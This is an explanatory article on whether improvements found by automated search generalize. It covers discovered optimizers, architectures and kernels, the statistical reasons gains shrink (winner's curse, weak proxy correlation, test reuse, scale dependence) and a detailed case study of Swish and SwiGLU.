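# How well machine-discovered improvements in neural network training and algorithms generalize

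## What do automated searches look for, and what counts as holding up?

Automated algorithm discovery uses computer search to find algorithms, or parts of machine learning systems, that people would otherwise design by hand. The practice grew quickly after 2016, when two researchers at Google Brain used one neural network to design others. Searches have since produced activation functions, optimizers, network architectures, low-level chip programs, packing rules and methods for multiplying matrices. Most of these searches ran on tasks far smaller than the ones their users cared about, so whether the gains hold elsewhere is an open question in each case.

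### What a search can change

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through an activation function, a simple nonlinear curve. Without this nonlinearity, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear operation. For years the usual choice was ReLU, max(x, 0), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

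Training sets the weights. The network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function turns its errors into one number, lower being better. Calculus then gives the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The optimizer converts gradients into changes of the weights, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. The long-standing default for language models, and so the rival that a new optimizer has to beat, is AdamW. Its update is

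w_new = w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

where m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and v a running average of their squares. Dividing by √v keeps weights with large gradients from taking outsized steps. The learning rate η sets the general step size, λ pulls weights towards zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. People fix η and λ before training starts. Settings of this kind are called hyperparameters, and a bad choice of them can make a good optimizer look poor.

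The arithmetic runs on GPUs or on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A kernel is the low-level program that carries out one operation on such a chip. Two kernels for the same matrix multiplication give the same answer, up to rounding, but may differ widely in speed, because much of the time is spent moving data. One decision in writing a kernel is tiling, or how to cut a large multiplication into blocks that keep both the memory and the arithmetic units busy.

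### The search loop

Searches for all these things run roughly the same loop. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, give a compact example.

1. People define a search space, the set of possible candidates. Here it held every function that one can assemble from a menu of parts such as sin(x), x² and max(x₁, x₂). The larger versions contained about 10¹² functions.
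2. The search program proposes a candidate.
3. It scores the candidate on a proxy task. In this case it trained a small image classifier with the new function for 10,000 steps, then measured accuracy on images that it had kept out of training. That score is the candidate's fitness.
4. It uses the fitness to decide what to keep or to imitate.
5. It goes back to step 2, thousands of times or more.

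The main differences between methods lie in steps 2 and 4. The activation function search used a reinforcement learning controller, a design that Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced for whole architectures. Their controller is a small neural network that writes out a design one choice at a time (filter height, filter width, number of filters), each choice depending on the ones before. The system builds and trains the network so described and treats its validation accuracy R as a reward. It then shifts the controller's weights θ in the direction

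(1/m) · Σₖ (Rₖ − b) · ∇ log P(design k)

where m is the number of designs in the batch, P is the probability that the controller gives to a design, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and b is a moving average of earlier accuracies. Designs that beat the recent average become more probable and the others less so. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks in this way, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs.

Evolutionary search doesn't use a controller. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved complete learning algorithms from 65 basic mathematical operations. Its program keeps a population of candidates. In each cycle it draws a few at random, copies the best, alters the copy (for example, by inserting an instruction or changing a constant), adds the altered copy to the population and deletes the oldest member. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023)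 applied the same cycle to optimizers, starting from a population of AdamW programs, and produced the optimizer Lion.

How much the search contributes depends on the space it searches. Chen and colleagues also scored more than two million random programs, and the best was clearly worse than AdamW. But in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) searched a space of carefully chosen building blocks, and picking at random did only slightly worse than the controller. The people who designed that space had already done much of the discovering.

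Random edits rarely improve a program and often break it. The third form of search uses a large language model to make the edits instead. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, FunSearch, developed at Google DeepMind. The user supplies a scoring function and a program skeleton with one function left for the model to write. Each prompt contains two earlier versions of that function in order of score, and the model writes the next. An evaluator runs the result and discards it if it crashes, exceeds its time limit or gives invalid output. The rest go into a database divided into "islands", subpopulations that evolve separately so that one early success does not take over the whole database. From time to time the system clears the worse half of the islands and refills them with programs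 from the better half. The published results took about a million model outputs.

AlphaEvolve is FunSearch's successor, and several later sections discuss its results. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user marks the blocks of code that may change and provides an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The system draws a parent program and some other good programs from its database, puts them into a prompt with their scores, and asks a language model for edits to the parent. It applies the edits, runs the evaluator and stores the new program. Two Gemini models write the edits, a fast one to produce more ideas and a stronger one to produce better ones. To save computing time, the system runs easy tests first and runs harder ones only on programs that do well.

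FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python and needed a test that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any language. It needs thousands of model outputs instead of millions, so it can spend about 100 compute-hours on a single candidate. AlphaEvolve did markedly worse in an ablation where the model always received the original program instead of its improved descendants, so the evolutionary search adds to what the language model achieves without it. A later system, *EvoX* (2026), also evolves the search strategy itself.

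What such a system finds also depends on what its user asks for. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways of running AlphaEvolve in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. In "search mode", it evolves programs that search for one good object, such as the densest packing of 11 shapes, and the programs don't need to work for 12. In "generalizer mode", the program has to work for any number n and is scored on a range of values. Only generalizer mode rewards generality directly, and they found it harder than search mode.

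### Proxy tasks and target tasks

Searches use proxies because testing every candidate on the target task would take too much compute. In work by Chen and colleagues, one proxy evaluation took at most 20 minutes on a single TPU V2 chip, while a target task could be more than 10,000 times larger and take days on 512 newer V4 chips. One search ran on 100 V2 chips for about 72 hours and scored 20,000 to 30,000 programs. If each evaluation had taken 10,000 times as much compute, the same search on the same chips would have lasted about 80 years.

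To reduce the computation a search needs, researchers shrink the model, the dataset, the number of training steps, or all three. Zoph and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images, then used the best design on ImageNet, where they trained on images about 300 pixels across. Even on the smaller dataset, their search used 500 GPUs for four days.

Some searches don't need a proxy. If the aim is a faster kernel and the kernel runs in milliseconds, the search can time it on the real chip. Other searches still depend on proxies, even with better search programs. *Janus* (2026), a system for fields where real evaluations are resource-intensive, has a language model write proxies that use fewer resources and revise them during the search. The proxies need revising because a search keeps moving towards new kinds of candidates, and a proxy that was accurate for early candidates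 may be inaccurate for later ones.

Discovered improvements are usually checked on held-out tasks. Real and colleagues used one group of tasks to run the search, a second to choose among its best results, and a third, which included datasets not used earlier, for the final comparison. A gain on the first group alone is weak evidence that an improvement generalizes, because the search may have overfit to those tasks.

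### Five axes of transfer

"It transfers" can mean several things, and a discovery may pass in one respect and fail in another.

The most money depends on whether improvements hold up in larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimizers with AdamW on language models of four sizes. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion weights but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. People designed most of these optimizers by hand, so shrinking gains are not limited to machine-discovered optimizers.

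An improvement may also fail to carry over to different data or, more broadly, a different domain. An optimizer that helps with photographs may do nothing for speech, and a packing rule may suit one company's mix of jobs but not another's. AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for training algorithms, is a demanding test of this. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest round, in which each entry had to use a single set of hyperparameters on nine tasks, including translation, speech recognition, medical image reconstruction and the prediction of molecular properties. The winner reached the required quality on six of the nine.

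The third axis is architecture, meaning whether a change still helps in a different network or in someone else's code for the same network. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) found that many published modifications to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought no improvement in a common test bed. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer modifications in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. Of 20 variants, including the unmodified baseline, two showed gains at 1.2 billion weights that remained significant after a strict statistical correction. One of those two failed to train at 3 billion weights from three different random starting points. All the variants shared one training recipe, however, and some that showed no significant gain might have done better with individual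 tuning.

Hardware matters most for kernels, because their value depends on how well they fit a chip's memory and arithmetic units, but it also affects optimizers. Kasimbeg and colleagues standardized the hardware to four Nvidia A100 GPUs, but two versions of the winning algorithm, written in different software frameworks, still reached the target on different sets of tasks.

The last axis is the strength of the baseline, which is the easiest to overlook because the discovery itself stays the same when the baseline changes. Wen and colleagues made training up to twice as fast by retuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe for a small language model. Many new optimizers had been reported to give a speedup of that size over the same recipe. In the 2026 AlgoPerf round, the second-place entry's settings made it in effect a very well-tuned AdamW.

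### Speedup and the three kinds of claim

Speedup is the number of tokens (word fragments) or the amount of time the baseline needs to reach a given result, divided by what the new method needs. Suppose a well-tuned AdamW needs 11 billion tokens of training text to reach a certain loss, and a new optimizer needs 10 billion. The speedup is 11/10, or 1.1. Against a badly tuned AdamW that needs 22 billion tokens, the same optimizer would show a speedup of 2.2. If the new optimizer's extra arithmetic makes each token take 10% longer to process, its speedup in time over the well-tuned AdamW is 1.1/1.1 = 1, which is no gain. A speedup therefore means little unless the reader knows the baseline and whether tokens or time were measured. AlgoPerf uses elapsed time. Wen and colleagues count tokens, reasoning that good engineering can keep the extra time per step of more elaborate optimizers below 10%.

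Training gains like these are statistical claims. Two runs that differ only in their random starting point end with slightly different results, so a small gain may be noise. Zhao and colleagues trained their baseline three times to measure this variation. How large a difference looks also depends on the measure used. One of their variants ended with a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average accuracy on 12 language tests was 16 percentage points lower.

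Testing a claim about running speed means checking correctness as well as time, because the output should stay the same. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for kernels written by language models, counts a kernel as a success only if it gives correct results and beats the baseline by a set factor. A poorly matched baseline can also inflate the speedup. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) traces most of the inflation in reported kernel speedups to a mismatch over TF32, a faster but less precise number format on Nvidia chips.

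A proved property needs no held-out test. AlphaEvolve's procedure for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications works for every such pair. The proof doesn't guarantee speed, though. A procedure with fewer multiplications may not run faster on a chip, because additions and data movement also take time, so any claim about speed would have to be measured.

### Adoption

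Wide use is some evidence that a discovery holds up, since engineers are unlikely to keep something that fails, but they also adopt methods for convenience. Ramachandran and colleagues point out that a user can switch from ReLU to their discovery, Swish, by changing one line of code. Lion stores one running average per weight where AdamW stores two, so an engineer short of memory might choose it even if it trains no faster. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), lists readable code and ease of deployment among the advantages of a scheduling rule that now runs in Google's data centers.

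The fact that few developers use a method is also poor evidence that it doesn't work. Wen and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers of large models had mostly stayed with AdamW despite years of claimed improvements. The notable exception was Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model. When Wen and colleagues ran their own tests, they found small but real gains from several of the optimizers that most developers had passed over.

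## Why can an improvement win the search and fail elsewhere?

Four things can make a gain shrink outside the search. The winning score may be partly luck. The proxy task may rank candidates differently from the target task. The search may have fitted its candidates to tests it used repeatedly. Or the gain may be real but depend on the model size, the data or the chip. Statisticians worked out much of the theory for other fields, and their formulas show roughly how large each effect can be.

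### Luck among many candidates

Write a candidate's score as

score = merit + noise

A candidate's merit is the average score it would get over endless repetitions of the proxy task. Noise is the part of a score due to chance, such as the random starting weights, the particular test examples or small variations in timing. Noise averages zero for any one candidate, so each score is an unbiased estimate of merit. But a search that takes the highest score tends to pick a candidate with lucky noise, so the winning score tends to overstate that candidate's merit. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect, also called the winner's curse, in business decisions.

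Suppose that n candidates all have the same merit, and that their noise is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The winner then looks better than it is by κ(n) · σ on average, where κ(n) is the expected value of the largest of n standard normal draws. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the formula

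κ(n) ≈ (0.2069 · ln ln n + 0.942)⁴

For n = 25,000, about the size of one search for Lion, κ is 4.08. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points between identical runs, the best of 25,000 equally good candidates would look about 0.8 points better than the average, but on average it would show no advantage in a rerun.

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, as κ rises from 3.24 for a thousand to 4.87 for a million. But it is proportional to the noise, so averaging four runs per candidate would halve it while using four times the compute.

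Real candidates differ in merit, so selection also finds real gains. If merits are normally distributed with standard deviation s, then on average a fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is real. Larger differences in merit therefore make the curse milder. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* that paper (2007) tabulates the expected overstatement when choosing among three options. It is 0.85 standard deviations of noise when the options are equal, 0.54 when their true values lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they lie three apart. The original paper had understated the middle figure as 0.22.

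Many proposals in a search are worse than what they would replace. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite that scores better. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements, depending on the model and task. The loops accept some harmful ones by luck. If a change lowers true performance by one standard deviation of noise and the loop still accepts it, its measured score is on average 1.53 standard deviations too high, so it looks like a gain of about half a standard deviation.

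Hu and Tang also compared their version of the noise model with real loops. When a loop accepted a rewrite in its first round, after scoring it on only 16 questions, the gain on those questions exceeded the gain on 600 held-out questions by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The noise model gave 9.0. The two figures were close only on average, and on one task the observed difference was 12.9 points while the noise model gave 7.0.

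### A proxy that ranks candidates differently

A proxy score can mislead even if it contains no noise. To see by how much, express each candidate's proxy and target performance as a distance from the average candidate, in standard deviations. If the two follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ, then

expected target gain = ρ · proxy gain

If the winner leads an average candidate by 4.08 on the proxy, its expected gain on the target is 2.04 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.41 when ρ is 0.1. Individual results scatter around these values with standard deviation √(1 − ρ²), so at ρ = 0.1 the winner would do worse on the target task than an average candidate about one time in three.

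Testing 30 candidates directly on the target task and keeping the best would also give an expected gain of 2.04. Testing just two would give 0.56, which is more than a proxy search over 25,000 candidates achieves at a correlation of 0.1. These gains are also relative to the average candidate, which is easy to beat. If the existing baseline is one standard deviation better than that average on the target task, the winner at ρ = 0.1 will probably do worse than the baseline.

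Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used this kind of model to explain why drug development became more expensive while screening molecules became much cheaper. They found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a screen and results in patients can offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in the screen's efficiency. Similarly, under the formulas above, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 in a search over 1,000 candidates helps as much as raising the number of candidates to about 11,500. Scannell and Bosley also separate reliability from predictive validity, and larger samples can improve only the first. Repeating measurements can therefore recover the correlation lost to noise, but not the correlation lost because the proxy measures the wrong thing.

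Much of the evidence on how high ρ is in practice comes from the choice of training data, where developers train small models on each candidate dataset before committing to a large model. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that the losses of small and large models were strongly correlated on four of six tasks and less so on two question-answering tests, and that the correlation generally rises as the small model gets closer in size to the large one. The choice of measure also matters, since the benchmark accuracy of very small models is noisy or no better than guessing, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out. *DataDecide* (2025) found that the probability a small model gives to the correct answer usually predicts the better dataset at least as well as accuracy does. These results may not hold for optimizers and architectures.

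A search can also choose a proxy that preserves the ranking of candidates. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) scores a varied set of starting candidates on every available test example, then picks a small subset of examples that ranks them in nearly the same order. This is sensible, but it checks the ranking only for early candidates. The subset may rank later candidates less accurately, because they may be of a different kind and their scores may be much closer together.

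### Tests that the search uses again

The calculation for luck treated the candidates as fixed in advance. In a real search, each new candidate depends on earlier scores, so the search can fit its candidates to the tests it uses. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random variables and assigned labels at random, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They then kept variables that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both the training data and the held-out data, and combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63% on the held-out data.

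*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), by much the same group, opened the field of adaptive data analysis. One of the group's arguments is that if a search receives k bits of feedback in total, that feedback can take at most 2ᵏ forms, which limits how many different candidates the search could have produced.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, applies the argument to program search. Let N be the number of test instances, drawn independently from some population, and let scores lie in a range of width B. For one candidate fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that its average score on the tests exceeds its true average by more than r with probability at most exp(−2Nr²/B²). With k bits of feedback there are at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ possible candidates, including the starting program. Multiplying the two numbers, setting the product equal to a small error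 probability β and solving for r gives

r = B · √( ((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's score is inflated by more than r. This limit grows as √(k/N), so quadrupling the amount of feedback, k, roughly doubles it, and quadrupling the number of instances, N, halves it.

This upper limit holds for any search. Gallego's matching lower bound also assumes that programs can recognize what kind of instance they are running on and perform better on some kinds than on others. Suppose there are m equally likely kinds, grouped in pairs. For each pair, one comparison of scores reveals which kind happens to be more common in the test set. The final program does better by δ on that kind and worse by δ on the other. Its true average doesn't change, but its expected score on the tests rises by at least (δ/8) · √(m/N), provided N is at least 4m. With 48 instances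 and 12 kinds, the search needs only six comparisons. On a 100-point scale with the largest possible δ, the lower bound is about 3 points of inflation, and Gallego's simulation produced 14.

Unpredictable tests make it harder for a program to win by special-casing the test inputs. Gallego proves that if the tester draws problem sizes from 100,000 equally likely values, a program with special code for a few of them gains almost nothing. The proof doesn't cover programs that exploit a range of sizes or a statistical pattern in the data.

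A search may inflate its score by much less than the bound allows. For Gallego's kernel searches, which used three test settings, r is 1.33B at 95% confidence even with only ten rounds and one bit of feedback per round. That is wider than the range of scores, so the bound excludes no amount of inflation. Reducing r to 0.1B would take about 530 settings, or about 67,000 if the search received full-precision timings. Even so, most of the winning kernels in Gallego's audit beat their starting versions on a held-out setting. The lower bound shows that some search can inflate its score, but not that a typical one does. Both bounds also apply only to new instances from the same population, so they can't predict what happens on a larger model or another chip.

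In Hu and Tang's experiments with loops that reused the same 16 questions in every round, the average overstatement reached 13.6 points after 11 to 20 rounds. With 256 questions, it was 1.7 points. An inflated score may still come with a large real gain. When they tested GEPA, a program that evolves instructions for language models, on a question-sorting task with 16 validation questions, it appeared to gain 38.8 points, and the held-out gain was 19.2. The search behind Lion showed a more serious problem, meta-overfitting, in which fitness kept rising while performance on held-out tests fell.

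### Gains that depend on conditions

Some gains are real and repeatable, but only under conditions like those of the proxy task. Running time gives a simple example. If a program spends a fraction f of its time on one operation, and a discovery makes that operation a times as fast, the whole program speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/a)

Suppose arithmetic takes 80% of the time on a small problem and 10% on a large one, and data movement takes the rest. Doubling the speed of the arithmetic makes the small problem run 1.67 times as fast, but the large one only 1.05 times as fast. Some of Gallego's kernel gains vanished for a similar reason, at sizes where memory bandwidth limited both the old and new versions.

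Training settings can even reverse a ranking. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a language model with 125 million weights on a collection of web text and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. The original won at one learning rate, and the stricter version won at a slightly higher one. An approximation for a single training step suggests why:

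change in validation loss ≈ −η · (g_val · g) + (η²/2) · gᵀHg

Here η is the learning rate, g the gradient on the training data, g_val the gradient of the validation loss and H a matrix describing how that loss curves. The first term measures whether the training data push the weights in a useful direction. The second grows with the square of η, so a dataset that gives a better direction can still lose when the steps are larger. When Wang and colleagues trained small models at a very low learning rate, the ranking of 23 datasets correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned models with a billion weights. A new optimizer changes the best learning rate directly, so comparing it with a baseline at one shared learning rate could also rank them wrongly.

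Model size can have the same effect. For example, the lead of newer optimizers over AdamW shrinks as models grow. The gain in small models was real, and repeating the runs at that size would only have confirmed it. Across many candidates, this kind of dependence appears as a weak correlation between proxy and target results. For a single discovery, the gain may follow a trend that a developer can measure at several sizes and extrapolate.

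### Which test exposes which cause

| Cause | What a held-out test shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | The gain shrinks when the winner runs again on the proxy task with new random seeds or new examples | Repeats |
| Weak correlation | The gain survives new proxy tests, but candidates rank differently on the target task | A closer proxy, and target tests of several finalists |
| Reused tests | The gain survives new random seeds but shrinks on fresh examples of the same kind | Fresh tests, less feedback, simpler candidates |
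| Dependence on conditions | The gain survives fresh proxy tests but changes with model size, data or hardware | Larger checks, varying one condition at a time |

These causes sometimes overlap. When the noise comes from a small test set, luck and reuse of that set both lead to a lower score on fresh examples, and using fresh examples helps with both.

Repeats and larger checks are feasible because only the finalists need them. Suppose a search takes its 30 best candidates out of 25,000, tests them without noise on the target task and keeps the best. Under the bivariate normal model, the expected target gain rises from 2.0 to about 3.4 standard deviations at ρ = 0.5, and from 0.4 to about 2.4 at ρ = 0.1. If the target tests are noisy, choosing among the finalists reintroduces the winner's curse, so the final winner needs another test that wasn't used to choose it.

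Fresh tests have to be large enough to detect the gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used, at a tenth of the search's evaluation budget. This removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, and they calculate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting a change did no better than keeping any change that scored higher. If fresh data are scarce, an algorithm from Dwork and colleagues can limit feedback from the held-out set. It returns the training score unless that differs from the held-out score by more than a threshold, in which case it returns the held-out score with added noise. In their experiment with random labels, it prevented the false 63% result.

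Restricting a search to simpler candidates limits the inflation because there are fewer of them. The largest search spaces for Swish contain 10¹² functions. If each function yields one trained network and 10,000 independent images test its accuracy, the same counting argument caps the inflation at 3.9 percentage points with 95% confidence, however much feedback the search receives. A space of programs hundreds of lines long is far larger, so the cap is looser. But the cap applies only to new images of the same kind, and a one-line formula can still lose its advantage in a larger network.

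## Did Swish and other discovered activation functions hold up?

Swish is the best-known activation function found by automated search. Its gains over ReLU carried over to larger image networks and, less consistently, to language tasks. Swish is now standard in open language models, but most of the benefit in those models comes from a separate design change. Researchers had also published the same formula before the search found it.

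### The 2017 search

Ramachandran and colleagues assembled their candidates from "core units". A core unit passes each of two inputs through a function of one variable, then combines the results with a function of two variables:

b(u₁(x₁), u₂(x₂))

There were 25 options for u, such as x, −x, x², |x|, sin x, tanh x and the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. There were ten for b, including addition, multiplication, the maximum and σ(x₁) · x₂. Some options contained a number β that the network learns along with its weights. With all these options, a single core unit allows 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 combinations, few enough to try them all. For longer formulas, where one unit's output feeds the next, the search used the reinforcement learning controller instead.

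The proxy network was ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10 with the candidate in place of ReLU. Formulas of one or two core units did best, and complicated ones consistently did worse. The winner was

f(x) = x · σ(βx)

The output is close to x for large positive x, where the sigmoid is close to 1, and close to 0 for large negative x. In between, the curve is smooth and dips below zero, with a minimum of about −0.28 near x = −1.28 when β is 1. A larger β sharpens the bend until the function looks like ReLU, while β = 0 gives the straight line x/2.

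### Tests on larger networks

Ramachandran and colleagues first tested eight of the top new functions in three larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They counted six of the eight as generalizing, which is generous, because one of the six, min(x, sin x), reached only 74.3% on CIFAR-100 in the DenseNet network, where ReLU reached 83.7%. Only Swish and max(x, σ(x)) matched or beat ReLU in all three networks. The worst of the eight, x · (sinh⁻¹ x)², scored 21 points below ReLU in one network, although it had also been among the best on the proxy task.

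Swish gained 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100 in ResNet-164, a much deeper relative of the network used in the search. It gained at most 0.2 points in the other two networks.

The ImageNet comparison covered Swish, ReLU and six other activation functions on five networks. The table gives accuracy in percent, from the best of three runs for the first two networks and from a single run for the other three.

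| Network | ReLU | Swish, β = 1 | Swish, trainable β | Best other function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile NASNet-A | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.2 | PReLU, 74.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 80.3 | Softplus, 80.4 |
| MobileNet | 72.0 | 74.2 | 74.2 | PReLU, 74.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.4 | 78.7 | 78.7 | Softplus, 78.7 |
| Inception-v4 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 79.3 | Softplus, 79.6 |

The usually quoted gains, 0.9 points on Mobile NASNet-A and 0.6 on Inception-ResNet-v2, come from the version of Swish with β fixed at 1. Swish beat ReLU in every network, but by only 0.1 points on Inception-v4, where ELU, another hand-designed function, also beat ReLU. The tests were fair to ReLU because each function was tried with at least three learning rates and the networks' designers had used ReLU.

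Swish with β = 1 never beat the best hand-designed activation function. But the best hand-designed function differed between networks, and nobody knows in advance which one to pick. PReLU, which learns its slope for negative inputs, matched Swish on the two networks for mobile devices but was a full point behind on Inception-v3.

In English-to-German translation with a 12-layer Transformer, Swish with β = 1 was again consistent, beating ReLU on all four test sets by 0.1 to 0.7 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Softplus, a smooth curve that had done well on the Inception networks, scored about 3 to 4 points below ReLU. The trainable version of Swish scored 0.2 points below ReLU on two of the four sets.

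### Was it a discovery?

*Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya) proposed x · σ(x) under the name SiLU in February 2017, eight months before the search appeared. According to the survey *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), SiLU was first used in programs that learn to play Tetris. The survey uses the name Swish only for the version with an adjustable β.

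Swish may not have come from the search. In the first version of their paper, *Swish*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) presented the function as their own design, inspired by the gates in older recurrent networks. They mentioned the search only in a footnote, as a further check on the function's quality. The second version, *Searching for Activation Functions*, presents the search as the source and acknowledges SiLU.

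Swish is better described as rediscovered than discovered. The functions available to the search already included σ(x₁) · x₂, so Swish takes only one core unit, with u₁ = βx and u₂ = x. The new part was the trainable β, which helped on Mobile NASNet-A but made little difference or did slight harm elsewhere.

Who thought of the formula first doesn't affect the transfer results, but because people had already found it, Swish is weak evidence that a search can find what people can't. The controller and the exhaustive search did not use the literature, yet they ranked a formula from reinforcement learning first. This suggests that the tests on the small CIFAR-10 network detected a real advantage.

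### An independent retest

Eger, Youssef and Gurevych (2019), in *Is it Time to Swish?*, compared 21 activation functions, including Swish and five others from the 2017 search, on eight language tasks. They ran 17 experiments on three kinds of network and, in each experiment, tested every function with the same 200 random hyperparameter settings.

With the best settings, Swish finished in the top three in 6 of the 17 experiments. Penalized tanh, a little-known hand-designed function, also did so in 6, and ReLU in 4. None of the other five discovered functions did so in more than 3. One of them, cos(x) − x, had beaten ReLU by a point on CIFAR-100 in ResNet-164, but it was among the worst functions in all three groups of language tasks.

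Eger and colleagues also averaged results over all 200 settings, which indicates what a developer can expect with little tuning. By this average, penalized tanh ranked in the top three in 16 experiments and Swish in at most three. The choice of function often mattered little. On sentence classification, the best and worst functions differed by only about 2 points after tuning. But on sequence tagging, where the network labels each word, the gap was almost 20 points, and Swish was in the leading group.

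### From Swish to SwiGLU

Swish reached today's language models through a change to the Transformer's feed-forward layer. The original layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, applies an activation function and multiplies by a second matrix:

act(xW₁)W₂

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first step with a gated linear unit, a design that Dauphin and colleagues had introduced in 2016. A gated unit computes two products of the input, applies the activation function to one and multiplies the two results number by number (⊗):

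(act(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

One branch can scale the other up or down. The gated layer is called SwiGLU when its activation function is Swish with β fixed at 1. The third matrix would add weights, so Shazeer made the gated layers a third narrower to keep the number of weights and the amount of computation constant.

Shazeer's experiment lets us separate the effect of the gate from that of Swish. The table gives the loss on held-out text after full training, where lower is better.

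| Activation function | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.648 |
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |

Without a gate, Swish was slightly worse than ReLU. Adding a gate to ReLU lowered the loss by 0.032, and replacing ReLU with Swish in the gated layer lowered it by another 0.009. By this measure, the gate accounts for nearly 80% of SwiGLU's advantage over ungated ReLU. Even a gated layer with no activation function beat every ungated layer.

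GELU, a hand-designed curve from 2016 with nearly the same shape as Swish, did just as well inside the gate. Shazeer trained each full-length model only once, but repeated shorter runs of the same model had standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.010. The difference between Swish and GELU could therefore be noise, and so could the 0.009 between Swish and ReLU. The gate's effect is well outside that range. After fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tests, SwiGLU also scored higher (74.6) than ReLU (72.8) and ungated Swish (72.4).

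Why gating helps is unclear. Shazeer attributed it to "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

Two later tests by developers of large models found less benefit from SwiGLU. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), models trained on 112 billion tokens averaged 42.95 on a set of language tests with SwiGLU and 42.79 with GELU. The developers chose GELU because SwiGLU ran more slowly. They later traced most of the slowdown to a layer width of 5,456, which did not divide evenly among the GPU's processing units, and recommended SwiGLU for future models. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports no clear gain on such tests either. It adds that SwiGLU needs a third more activation memory per weight in the layers that use it, and the Falcon developers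 were training on GPUs with only 40 gigabytes. However, they had reused GPT-3's hyperparameters without retuning them for SwiGLU, and averages over language tests are a less sensitive measure than loss.

### What current models use

Most developers of open models nevertheless chose SwiGLU. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the families that adopted it, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey of open models last updated in April 2026, says SwiGLU has replaced functions like GELU. Google's Gemma instead uses a gate with GELU, as *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) notes. Developers of closed models rarely publish which activation function they use.

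Swish has needed one fix in very large models. Its output has no upper limit for positive inputs, so a gated layer, which multiplies two branches together, can produce extreme values. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports instability while training trillion-parameter models. Capping the gate branch at 10 and keeping the other branch between −10 and 10 removed the extreme values without hurting performance. A short run on a ResNet-20 would be very unlikely to reveal this problem.

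These models use x · σ(x), the SiLU formula, without Swish's trainable β, inside a gate that people designed. The search still had some influence, since Shazeer took the function from Ramachandran and colleagues and used their name for it.

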